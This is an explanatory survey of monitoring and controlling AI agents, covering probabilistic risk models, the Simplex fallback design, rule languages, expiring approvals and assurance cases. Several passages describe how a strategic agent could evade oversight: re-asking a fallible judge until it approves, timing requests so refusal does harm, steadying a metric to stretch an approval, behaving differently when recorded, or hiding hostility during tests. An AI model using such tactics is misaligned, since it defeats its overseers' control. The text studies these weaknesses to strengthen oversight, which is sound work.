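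Driving needs the weaker guarantee because the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps, so the eventual outcome depends on the ratio between very small probabilities. Suppose a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of colliding and the same chance of arriving. The probability that it eventually collides is 50%, but this rises to 67% if the chance of colliding is really 2 in 100,000 per step. To avoid an impractical number of runs, the researchers stopped adding one to the counts for the driving chains, so any transition they had not recorded was treated as impossible.

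The guarantee covers errors in estimating a chain's probabilities, but it assumes that a chain with those states is the right model. More runs would not correct a poor choice of states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the abstraction may leave out something relevant. The three kitchen questions, for example, do not cover whether there is a towel beside the burner. In the server pool, "risky edit" includes both correcting a typing error and rewriting the rule that distributes traffic, so an agent that moves from small corrections to large rewrites could become much more dangerous while making the same number of risky edits.

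The agent's history may also matter. Suppose the first risky edit in a task causes an outage 5% of the time and each later one 25%, perhaps because the agent tries bolder repairs after the first one fails. As before, the agent returns to normal work after 70% of risky edits. A chain with one state for all risky edits correctly puts the risk for a whole task at 2.6%. But it puts the eventual risk at 10.3% during every risky edit, which is right for the first but too low for later ones, where the true risk is 30.3%. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would let them all proceed. Adding a question about whether the agent has already made a risky edit in this task would correct the model, but someone would have to think of including it.

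*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes tests for this kind of problem. One compares the chain with a model in which the next step depends on the last two states. This test rejected the chain for all 15 sets of simulated runs that had this longer memory, whereas a test based only on how long successful runs took rejected it for none. The comparison would miss the server agent's growing boldness, because the state before a risky edit is always normal work, whether it is the first or the third. The paper also acknowledges that its simulated data do not show that real agents' runs fit a Markov chain.

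*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses agents' records to recover state machines, which map the steps that can follow one another. A single machine fitted the records of four language models on a tool-use benchmark, and the agents' behaviour seemed to depend more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model. If this holds more widely, an overseer might keep the states of its chain when a supplier updates the model without notice. It would still have to relearn the probabilities, because two models can take the same kinds of steps and cause outages at very different rates.

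### Models that learn while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that, unlike ProbGuard, adds new data to its model during operation. The model is a Markov decision process, which extends a Markov chain by separating the agent's choice of action from its chance result. For example, the agent chooses to run a set of tests, but whether they pass is a matter of chance. The monitor adds each new step to its counts, and a background program regularly passes the updated model to Storm.

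Koohestani demonstrates the idea on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The learned model might show that, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The monitor can use such figures to estimate the chance of a successful fix and the number of cycles the agent still needs. A very high cycle estimate suggests the agent is stuck in a loop, so the monitor could stop it before it uses up its budget.

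AgentGuard is a proof of concept that shows engineers can connect such a monitor to an existing agent. It does not show how accurate the predictions are or whether they improve the agent's work. Developers also have to define the states by hand. Koohestani warns that repeatedly checking a complex model could be slow, a problem ProbGuard avoids because its chain stays the same. Formulas like those for the dressing robot could reduce the delay, as long as only the probabilities change and not the states.

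A follow-up paper, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), replaces the hand-made states with states learned from the agent's records. Developers choose which variables to record, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. The program looks for the yes-or-no question that best predicts which tool the agent will use next, and divides the recorded situations by the answer. It repeats this within each group until further questions add little, and each final group becomes a state.

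A planned refinement stage would check whether the agent had ever taken the path behind a predicted failure. If it had not, the program would split one of the states on that path, because a state that combines dissimilar situations can create a false path. The team had not built this stage when it published in January 2026.

TriCEGAR also looks for unusual runs. After a fixed number of steps, it multiplies the probabilities of the results so far and compares the product with the products from earlier runs of the same length. In a test with 1,000 normal runs of simple file operations and 1,000 runs with planted anomalies, it detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about that balance. The operations were random rather than the work of an agent with a task, so the test gives little evidence about detecting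 an agent's misconduct. TriCEGAR calculates the probability of each result given the tool the agent chose, so an odd choice of tool followed by a normal result may look normal.

### Best and worst cases

Separating choices from chance allows an overseer to ask how bad things could get if the agent chose differently. Suppose that, whenever the server agent is doing normal work, it can choose between a routine step and a risky edit. If it never makes a risky edit, the probability of an outage is 0. If it makes one at every opportunity, the equation is

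r = 0.7r + 0.1

and the probability is 33.3%. The 3.0% from the original chain lies between these limits because it reflects the agent's usual mix of choices.

TriCEGAR calculates the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure. Koohestani and colleagues suggest using these as conservative signs of risk, but both assume that the agent makes the most favourable choices of tools. They can show that an agent is likely to fail even if it chooses well. An overseer that doubts the agent's choices needs the highest possible probability of failure instead, because the lowest is 0 in the server pool whatever the agent intends.

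The worst-case figure also depends less on the agent's habits staying the same. It remains 33.3% if the agent starts making risky edits three times as often, while the 3.0% figure no longer holds. But it still assumes that a risky edit causes an outage 10% of the time. TriCEGAR defines an action by the type of tool, so two edits count as the same action even if one corrects a comment and the other deletes the traffic rules. The model therefore treats an edit's consequences as chance, even though the agent decides what to write. TriCEGAR also treats results it has never observed as impossible, so the true worst case could be higher than its estimate.

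### Where behaviour must stay the same

ProbGuard and AgentGuard both depend on the stable-response assumption, that behaviour observed under one supervision policy will persist under another. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs recorded before the monitor starts to intervene. If the monitor halts the agent, the assumption matters less, because the chain only has to be accurate until the first alarm, provided the agent does not expect the monitor. If the monitor re-prompts the agent instead, the agent continues with a warning in its instructions that was absent from the recorded runs. If the warning makes the agent more careful, the old chain will overestimate the risk and may keep triggering alarms.

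AgentGuard's data reflect how the agent behaves under current supervision, so they become outdated when the overseer changes its policy. Suppose the overseer reviews every command while it learns the server-pool chain, then announces fewer reviews because the model gives a risk of only 3.0%. The agent then goes from normal work to a risky edit in 30% of steps, up from 10%, and continues normal work in 40%, down from 60%. The true risk rises to 7.7%, but the model still gives 3.0% until new data arrive.

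Tests before deployment involve a similar assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that start an agent at each stage of a dangerous task and record whether it gets through. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. The researchers calculate, with 97.5% confidence, that its risk of completing the task in deployment stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress.

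Both figures rely on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that an agent in deployment is no more likely to pass a stage than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, and it is not enough for it to hold on average. If a hidden condition makes the agent pass every stage in 5% of deployments and fail every stage in the rest, multiplying the pass rates for a two-stage task gives a risk of 0.25%, while the true risk is 5%. An agent that is secretly hostile in a few deployments could produce this pattern.

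### What updating can and cannot repair

Updating a model during operation can correct a poor first estimate and follow changes that appear in the data, such as a less reliable tool or a new version of the language model. How quickly it does so depends on how much weight old data keep. Suppose 200 risky edits have caused 20 outages, and an update to the language model then triples the outage rate to 30%. After 20 more edits and 6 more outages, an estimate that counts all edits equally is 26/220, or 11.8%, still far below the new rate. Giving each edit 0.8 times the weight of the next one makes the estimate respond much faster, but the estimate then varies a great deal by chance because it rests on the equivalent of only about nine edits, no matter how long the overseer has been watching.

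These corrections also come after the harm. The overseer in the earlier example doubled its estimate because three outages had occurred. Learning this way may be acceptable when the harm is a short interruption to a news site, but not when an action can't be undone. For such actions, an overseer has to learn from near misses or from trials on a copy of the system.

A strict monitor can prevent its own model from improving. With a threshold of 0.9, the overseer halts the server agent at every risky edit and never learns whether the edit would have caused an outage. If the true chance of an outage is 2% rather than the estimated 10%, the halts are unnecessary, but the overseer gets no new results to correct the estimate. It could get some by running a sample of the halted edits on a copy of the site.

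Updating the probabilities does not add states that the model lacks. When the overseer blocks one route, an agent pursuing a goal may take another that the model does not represent or that rarely appears in its data. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carried out transactions, in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in twenty without a mistake or a violation, because they turned to unsafe routes that the monitor did not block. This is only one study, but it illustrates why an overseer should be wary of probabilities it learned before it began blocking actions.

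Whether updating the model can correct for strategic conduct depends on what the overseer records. If the agent makes more risky edits because it expects fewer reviews, but the overseer still logs every command, the change will show up in the new data. If fewer reviews also mean fewer records, the overseer may miss it. And if the agent knows it is being recorded, more data will only refine the estimate of how it behaves while recorded.

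An overseer can include supervision in the model by adding a question about whether the agent has reason to expect a review, and learning separate probabilities for each answer. In the example above, this gives two risk estimates, 3.0% and 7.7%. The overseer needs runs under both conditions, and the answers must reflect what the agent actually expects. The model still provides no estimates for a policy that the overseer has never tried. Those require assumptions about what the agent wants and what it knows about the checks, as in the game models in a later section.

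## Stepping in before harm is done

An estimate of risk helps an overseer only if the overseer can act on it in time. The overseer can react after the agent breaks a rule, act on a forecast that the agent is likely to break one, or filter the agent's actions, checking each one before it runs. Suppose the agent that maintains the server pool is about to restart every machine at once. A reactive overseer detects the outage and brings the machines back. A predictive overseer pauses the agent earlier, because similar sequences of commands have often ended in outages. A filter refuses the restart command.

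Reacting requires only a measurement, but the harm has already begun by then, so it suits harms the owner can tolerate for a while. Forecasting allows earlier intervention but needs a model of how the agent usually behaves, so it depends on the stable-response assumption. Filtering requires estimating what an action would do, often without having to predict the agent's next choice. It fails if the estimate is wrong or if the agent can bypass the filter.

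### Remedies take time

Adding a server to a busy site can take minutes, while removing optional content takes effect almost immediately. In *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, Moreno, Cámara and colleagues call the delay between starting a remedy and seeing its effect "tactic latency". It is also common outside data centres. For example, a GPS receiver switched off to save power may need about a minute to find its position again.

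A planner that ignores how long each remedy takes to start working can choose the wrong one. Suppose a surge of readers will last five minutes. An extra server earns €3 a minute once it is running but takes three minutes to start, so it earns €6 before the surge ends. Switching to plain text earns only €2 a minute but works at once, so it earns €10. A planner that compares only what each remedy earns per minute once in place would choose the server, which is better only if the surge lasts more than nine minutes.

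Some remedies cannot take effect in time. Cámara, Moreno and colleagues, in *Stochastic Game Analysis and Latency Awareness for Self-Adaptation*, give the example of a load that will rise within 5 seconds when a new server takes 10 seconds to start. They also describe how a loop can overcompensate by renting a second server because pages are still slow while the first is starting. To avoid this, the loop's model has to include remedies already under way.

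Cámara and colleagues calculated that, under the worst possible pattern of traffic, ignoring the delay reduced the utility that Znn.com could guarantee by between 10% and 35%, with larger losses for longer delays. The planner that ignored the delay also did 25% to 48% worse than it had predicted. Giving it the option of reducing content made no difference, because it always rated the extra server higher.

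In a later experiment, Moreno and colleagues used a real auction application and traffic recorded at the 1998 football World Cup website. With server delays of one to four minutes, their planner produced more utility and far fewer late responses than a simpler one. The simpler planner ignored the delay and looked only one minute ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each difference. The researchers ran each planner once per delay, on one system.

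An overseer also has to allow for its own delays. Suppose a faulty script makes the agent rent a server every 10 seconds. The overseer reads the bill once a minute, takes 15 seconds to decide, and takes 30 more to withdraw the agent's access. In the worst case, the agent rents 11 more servers in the 105 seconds before it loses access. The overseer therefore has to act while the budget still has room for 11 servers, before the agent has overspent.

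### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, built this kind of safety margin into a design for control systems, which he described in a 2001 article. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify, such as a neural network, by pairing it with a simpler one they can. It works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
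2. The switch works out which states the system could reach if it carried out that command.
3. If the trusted fallback could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the switch accepts the command.
4. Otherwise, the switch rejects the command and the fallback takes over.

The recovery region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment, because in some of those it is already too late for the fallback to prevent harm. Foo points out, in slides on Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* that share its title, that braking a car just before it hits a wall cannot prevent the collision.

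Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a car that is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. It is safe now but will hit the wall in a second. Suppose that 3 metres per second is its top speed and that braking slows it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then

3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres

If the switch checks every half second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres before the next check. The switch can therefore leave the untrusted controller in charge only if the car is at least 3.75 metres away. At 3 metres, the fallback can still stop the car if it brakes immediately, but not if it starts braking at the next check.

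The guarantee holds because the system starts in the recovery region and the switch accepts only commands that keep it there, so whenever the switch rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle. This argument does not depend on why the untrusted controller chose its commands, so it does not need the stable-response assumption. In principle, the guarantee covers a strategic component as well as a faulty one.

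*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the same principle with sorting. An unverified fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or delete any. A verified checker then tests whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program runs out of time, a slow but verified program sorts it instead. The result is correct no matter what does the fast sorting, even a person.

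Keeping a fallback available may restrict what the main system can do. The Boeing 777's normal flight software is much more complex than its secondary controller, which uses control laws from the older 747. Sha writes that the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the older laws can handle so that the fallback remains available, even if the newer software could fly safely beyond that range.

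The guarantee needs several conditions:

- Faults in the untrusted controller cannot corrupt the switch or the fallback.
- The switch and the fallback always run on time.
- The fallback works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have allowed for.
- Engineers can separate a minimum safe service from the features they would like to have.
- Sensors can measure whether the system is safe, and their readings are sound.
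- The engineers know the recovery region, or a cautious estimate of it.

Designers do not always meet the timing condition. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) reports that existing fallback designs do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

Model cars sometimes collided in a laboratory where Crenshaw worked, and the sensors were the weak point. Crenshaw's redesigned camera system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also gave a confidence level for each position, so that other components could stop a car whose location was uncertain.

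For an AI agent, the conditions on corruption and sensors match the premises of separation discussed earlier. The recovery region is harder to determine. Engineers can calculate one for a car from its speed and brakes, and for many control systems with established mathematical tools, but no comparable equations describe what an arbitrary script will do to a server pool. Foo's slides mention that chemical plants often lack a precise model too, and that engineers may have to find the region by experiment. They could do the same for an agent with a few well-understood tools, but not for every command an agent might write.

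### Rules for AI agents

Engineers can write rules about particular actions without calculating a recovery region. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is that the agent is about to transfer money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation.

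A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. If every condition in the check holds, the program can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider. Having the model reconsider relies on the agent's cooperation, as ProbGuard's re-prompting does.

The researchers tested the rules in three domains. They gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it wrote programs for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories, the programs did not contain the requested flaw. Without those categories, the share rises to 91%, in line with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. Acting as the user, the researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 that they judged harmless.

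In simulated household tasks, the rules eliminated hazardous outcomes in nine of ten categories, and the tenth had none to begin with. The agent completed 54.3% of safe tasks with the rules, down from 58.6% without them. In the third domain, self-driving software complied with the rules in all eight traffic scenarios.

These are good results for known dangers. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the datasets' descriptions of the risks, so the tests show that the language can express such rules, but not that an owner would think of the right ones. The programming test included no ordinary instructions, so it doesn't measure how often false alarms would occur in normal work.

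Having a language model write the rules saves effort but leaves more gaps. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. In the household tasks, they missed 29% of the unsafe cases (a recall of 71%). The paper also reports that they stopped 95.56% of the risky cases, but that figure is their precision, the share of their alarms that were correct. One generated rule banned all pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering a plant. Another made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

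Translating requirements into formal rules is a problem elsewhere too. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Simplex accepts a command only if the fallback could deal with its consequences, whereas rules like AgentSpec's allow by default any action they don't match. One suggested check looks for a particular deletion command in the agent's code, but an agent pursuing a goal might delete the same files with a different command, without intending to avoid the rule. The owner could reverse the default by listing permitted actions, as in the robot's catalogue in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, but the agent would then have fewer ways to solve problems.

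Speed is the main advantage of rules. Wang and colleagues found that each check took about 3 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose tasks took 25 seconds on average. Using a language model to check each action may catch dangers that no rule covers, but it takes longer, and the situation can change before the check finishes.

### Approvals that expire

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens. They recorded runs of five simulated self-adaptive systems. A fixed program, the reference checker, judged whether each proposed action was acceptable when it was proposed and again several steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in SimDex, which distributes computing jobs, and in 48.4% in DeltaIoT, the network of wireless sensors.

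These figures include refusals that would have become approvals, which are missed opportunities rather than dangers. The effect of waiting also varied by system. In mRUBiS, the simulated marketplace, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In DeltaIoT it was already about 48% after one step, so a slightly faster judge would hardly have helped.

The researchers' remedy is to give each approval an expiry time. The basic formula is

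steps until expiry = distance from the limit / recent change per step

Suppose a network may lose at most 0.10 of its data packets. It is losing 0.06, and this figure has recently changed by 0.01 a step. The approval is then good for

(0.10 − 0.06) / 0.01 = 4 steps

If the system takes a step every 0.25 seconds and is ready to act 2 seconds after the measurement, the approval is already 8 steps old. It has expired, so the fallback applies. The approval would have been usable if no more than a second had passed. Its age counts from the measurement, not the verdict, because the verdict describes the situation at the time of the measurement.

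The recent change is a running average that weights the latest change at 0.1 and the previous average at 0.9. A sudden jump can therefore make an approval wrong long before it expires. Shraga and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic and not a safety guarantee.

The next table gives the share of approvals that were correct at first but wrong eight steps later.

| System | Without expiry times | With expiry times |
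|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | 6.8% | 0% |
| SimDex | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A system could also reach zero by never acting on an approval, so performance matters too. The researchers examined performance only in DeltaIoT, where it was as good with expiry times as without them. Rejecting every approval older than a fixed age made performance considerably worse.

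In this test, the reference checker issued the approvals instead of a language-model judge. In a separate test on DeltaIoT, four language models issued them, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were wrong by the time they were used. Those figures include both errors of judgement and approvals that had expired. The researchers did not test the expiry method on the models' approvals. They also excluded deliberate manipulation, so the results cover systems that change on their own, but not agents that try to exploit the delay between approval and use.

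Language models can be much slower than in the example. The agents in Kara and colleagues' experiments typically took at least 11 seconds per decision, or 44 quarter-second steps. A person can take even longer to reply. An overseer could have a slow judge list the facts its approval depends on, then use fast rules to check those facts again just before the action runs.

### Halfway through a database migration

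The fallback itself may be unsafe. Shraga and colleagues warn that neither doing nothing nor stopping an agent halfway through a task is inherently safe.

Suppose the agent has to convert the news site's million articles to a new database format while the site is offline. It converts 50,000 articles a minute, so the job takes 20 minutes, and the owner accepts at most 30 minutes offline. If the overseer simply stops the agent partway through, the articles will be in two formats and the site cannot reopen.

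A trusted script can convert the articles back at 25,000 a minute. After t minutes of conversion, undoing the work takes 2t minutes, so it fits within the limit only if

t + 2t ≤ 30

which means that the overseer has to begin within the first 10 minutes. If it needs two minutes to detect a fault and start the script, and the agent keeps working in the meantime, the last fault it can deal with in this way occurs at minute 8.

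If the agent stalls at minute 12, undoing its work would keep the site offline until minute 36. A trusted script that works at the agent's speed could finish the job by minute 20, so finishing is now the safe fallback. But if the conversion is damaging articles, finishing would damage more of them, and neither finishing nor undoing would bring the site back intact and on time.

Engineers can avoid most of this by converting a copy and leaving the original alone. If the migration fails, they can then point the site back to the original, which might take seconds at any stage. Keeping both copies requires twice the storage. The fallback also stops working cleanly once the site reopens on the new database, because readers' new comments exist only there unless the site saves them in both places. For software, then, engineers partly build the recovery region in advance, and the overseer could refuse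 to let a migration begin without one.

### Irreversible actions

Simplex requires that the fallback can keep the system safe after an action, even if the action itself cannot be reversed. Paying €20 for a server may be irreversible, but it does no harm if the budget allows it. Publishing customers' addresses would not meet this requirement, because no later action can make them private again.

The same command can be acceptable at one time and not at another. If the site has three backups, deleting the first two still leaves a way to recover, but deleting the third does not. A rule based only on the command would treat all three deletions alike, so the rule must also take into account how many backups remain.

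When an action has no adequate fallback, reacting afterwards is too late, and a forecast helps only if it leads to a refusal in time. The overseer has to filter the action before it takes effect. Often it can first make the action reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a store that the agent cannot empty, or by holding an email to subscribers for ten minutes before sending it. It can also limit the harm by sending the email to a hundred subscribers first. Sha mentions a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine and has to remain safe whatever they do. Such a pump can limit how much it gives, even though it cannot take back a dose.

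When none of these measures is possible for an action, the overseer has to refuse it or refer it to a person. But refusing too much can keep an agent from finishing its work. With ProbGuard's strictest halting, the household agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks.

### When the agent chooses the moment

A managing system that checks a server pool on a fixed schedule chooses when to look. An overseer that waits for an agent's requests lets the agent choose, and this can matter even if the agent has no model of the overseer. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a particular dangerous command 5% of the time, independently at each request. If the agent simply keeps asking, the probability of at least one approval in 20 requests is

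1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The overseer can reduce this risk by making a refusal stand until the relevant facts change.

A strategic agent could also time its request so that refusing would do harm. It might fill the disk during a migration and then ask to delete the old database when the only alternative is a crash. Under the Simplex rule, the overseer should step in before the disk gets that full, because its fallback should never depend on approving the agent's next request. Checking the whole plan at the start would also help, although the agent may depart from it.

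Expiry times based on recent change are easier to exploit. In the packet-loss example, the approval was good for 4 steps and the system needed 8. If an agent that controls the network keeps the loss steady at 0.06, the running average of recent change falls by a tenth at each step. After seven steps, or less than two seconds, it is about 0.0048, and the formula gives

0.04 / 0.0048 ≈ 8.3 steps

The approval now lasts long enough, and after receiving it the agent can let the loss rise again. To prevent this, the overseer can replace the recent change with the largest change the agent could cause. If that is 0.02 a step, the approval lasts only 2 steps, however calm the network has been. The overseer would then have to use the fallback more often, including with agents that never intended to exploit the delay.

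## Guarantees when the agent or the overseer changes

An approval for a single action can go out of date within seconds. A certificate for a whole system usually lasts longer, but it also depends on facts that can change. Suppose engineers give the agent that maintains the server pool 300 test tasks, and it breaks no rule. They can then claim with 95% confidence that it breaks a rule in no more than 1% of such tasks, because an agent with a 1% rate would pass all 300 with a probability of only

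0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

If the supplier then replaces the language model, the 300 results describe an agent that is no longer in use. The certificate can also lapse if the owner adds a tool, the tasks become harder or the overseer changes its rules. ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is similarly limited because it covers only a chain learned from past runs.

Such changes are routine. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, point out that a new prompt, model or interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. They give the example of Claude Research, in which a lead agent delegates searches to other agents. Because an update could reach agents halfway through a task, Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually. During such a transition, a certificate has to cover both versions. The 355 papers that Ge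 and colleagues review contain many controlled evaluations but less evidence from sustained operation.

### Perpetual assurances

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) treats assurance as a process that lasts as long as the system does. People and software continually produce evidence that the system meets its requirements and add it to the assurance argument. Evidence about parts that uncertainty hardly affects can come from ordinary testing and proof before deployment. The rest has to wait until the missing facts can be gathered from the running system.

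In this scheme, software continuously observes the sources of uncertainty, turns the observations into estimates, such as bounds on a failure rate, and derives new evidence from them. People supply evidence that software cannot produce and audit the result, so the argument has to be in a form they can read. For the server pool, software could repeat a set of test tasks every night and recalculate the risk of an outage. A person would decide whether those tasks still resemble the agent's work and whether the risk is acceptable.

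Updating the argument in time is harder for an AI agent than for most software. Weyns and colleagues require the new argument to be ready before the system starts any operation that the old one did not cover. The owner can meet this requirement for a planned change by testing the new version first. But outside suppliers may change their components without notice, which Weyns and colleagues list as a source of uncertainty. If the nightly tests finish at 6 a.m. and the supplier updates the model at 7 a.m., the agent works for most of a day without valid evidence. A contract that lets the owner decide when to change versions would prevent this better than more frequent testing.

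The process also needs evidence about its own tools and human activities. For example, a model checker that produces evidence during operation needs certification for that use. If a language model judges the agent's actions, the owner also needs evidence about that model, and this evidence may become invalid whenever the supplier updates the model.

### An assurance case that software completes

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method for producing part of this evidence automatically. Engineers use it to build assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. An assurance case divides a main claim into smaller ones until a test, a proof or other evidence can support each of them. Engineers start from a reusable template with gaps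 for evidence. They fill some gaps before deployment, and the feedback loop fills the others while the system runs.

One example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures ocean properties such as temperature. If its sensors slow down or fail, the feedback loop changes the vehicle's speed or switches sensors on and off.

| Claim | Evidence | When it is produced |
|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the feedback loop works correctly | A set of tests, reusable for other systems | Before deployment |
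| The loop cannot get stuck | Model checking of the loop's design | Before deployment |
| The vehicle stops if the loop finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in sensor rates | Model checking of the loop's design | Before deployment |
| The vehicle takes at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres | Calculation from current sensor rates | After each change |
| The sensors use at most 120 joules every 10 metres | Calculation from current sensor rates | After each change |
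| No other suitable configuration has a lower cost | Comparison of the options | After each change |

The evidence produced before deployment and the structure of the argument stay fixed. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, and its only active sensor takes 5 measurements a second, of which 90% are accurate enough. The vehicle covers 10 metres in 5 seconds, so the sensor takes 25 measurements over that distance and about 22.5 are accurate enough. If the sensor slows to 4 measurements a second, only 18 are, and the old evidence no longer supports the claim.

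The loop can respond by slowing the vehicle to 1.6 metres per second. The vehicle then takes 6.25 seconds to travel ten metres, which brings the number of accurate measurements back to 22.5 if the share of accurate ones does not change. If each measurement uses 4 joules, the measurements use 100 joules in total, also within the limit. The loop adds these results to the assurance case and stores the new version. Auditors can inspect every version, and in systems under human supervision, operators can use the new case to decide whether to approve a major change.

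Calinescu and colleagues also applied ENTRUST to a currency-trading system, which skips an order if it cannot find a suitable set of services within 2 seconds. The two examples show that the method can work for quite different kinds of software. In both, however, the researchers assume that the controlled system and its requirements are correct, and they leave the evidence for that to other methods. This is reasonable for a vehicle whose motors engineers have tested thoroughly, but in the server pool the controlled system is the AI agent, which is the part in most doubt.

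The rule that stops the vehicle would carry over best to an agent. Like Simplex, it does not depend on why the controlled system behaves as it does, although it needs a safe way to stop. The evidence produced during operation carries over less well because it relies on the stable-response assumption, which may fail once the overseer checks less because of a good record.

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) reviews ENTRUST alongside other methods for keeping assurance cases up to date. One proposal for systems of systems divides the case into modules to make it easier to manage. If a tool changed, an agent's owner could renew only the module for that tool. Dividing the case would save less work when the language model is replaced, because a new model could affect every module that relies on the agent's judgement.

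### Two checks with the same blind spot

An assurance case may combine several checks, and its strength depends on how often they fail together. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of violations. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If they miss exactly the same violations, the second check adds nothing and 5% still get through. For two checks with the same miss rate p, the general formula is

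probability that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p = 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 gives 0.7%, almost three times the figure for independent errors, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 2.6%. An owner who knows nothing about the correlation can claim only that the pair does at least as well as the better check alone.

Engineers can measure the overlap by planting known violations. If each check misses 50 out of 1,000 and the misses are independent, two or three violations should get past both. If 20 do, the combined miss rate is 2%, eight times the expected rate. A small test is much less informative. If a single check misses 5 out of 100, engineers can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 10%.

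### Bounding the risk without assuming independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that calculates the worst case over all the ways errors might coincide. The paper applies it mainly to agents that work with files and must not send sensitive data to outsiders. A monitor tracks how each command affects the data. A copy is sensitive if the original was, and a merged file is sensitive if either part was. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.

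In one example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and wants to email the merged file. File A is sensitive with a probability of 0.9 and file B with a probability of 0.2, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these are independent, the probability that redacted file A is still sensitive is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%

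In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive, which raises 0.09 to 0.1. File B is also sensitive only when the redaction of file A has worked, so the two risks never overlap and the probability of a leak is

0.1 + 0.2 = 30%

A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email only if it used the second figure. The gap can be much larger. An agent might redact a sensitive file twice with a tool that fails 10% of the time. The chance that both attempts fail is 1% if the failures are independent, but still 10% if the tool misses the same names each time.

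An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The researchers therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its result is never below the exact worst case, so the approximation may make the monitor block too much, but never too little for the error rates it was given.

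The researchers tested the method on recorded runs from two collections, Intercode and ATBench, leaving out runs too large to calculate the exact worst-case risk. They set the risk limit at 20%, 50% and 80%. The method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked did exceed it. A method that assumed independence blocked only 60% to 70% of the actions over the limit in Intercode and 79% to 92% in ATBench. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, which is practical for most agents.

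Because the tools' error rates were randomly generated, these results show only how closely the approximation matches the exact worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. Suppose an agent merges two files from the same folder, each with a 20% chance of being sensitive. Assuming independence gives a risk of 36%, but if the files are always sensitive together, the true risk is 20%. In a version of the Intercode test where the researchers specified that the input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the independent method's blocks were correct at the strictest limit, compared with 98% for the new method. Knowing how errors are related can therefore help a monitor avoid blocking useful work as well as prevent harm.

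Without such information, the worst-case estimate becomes less useful as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% under independence. The monitor also needs a rule for each tool, and nobody can write one in advance for an arbitrary script.

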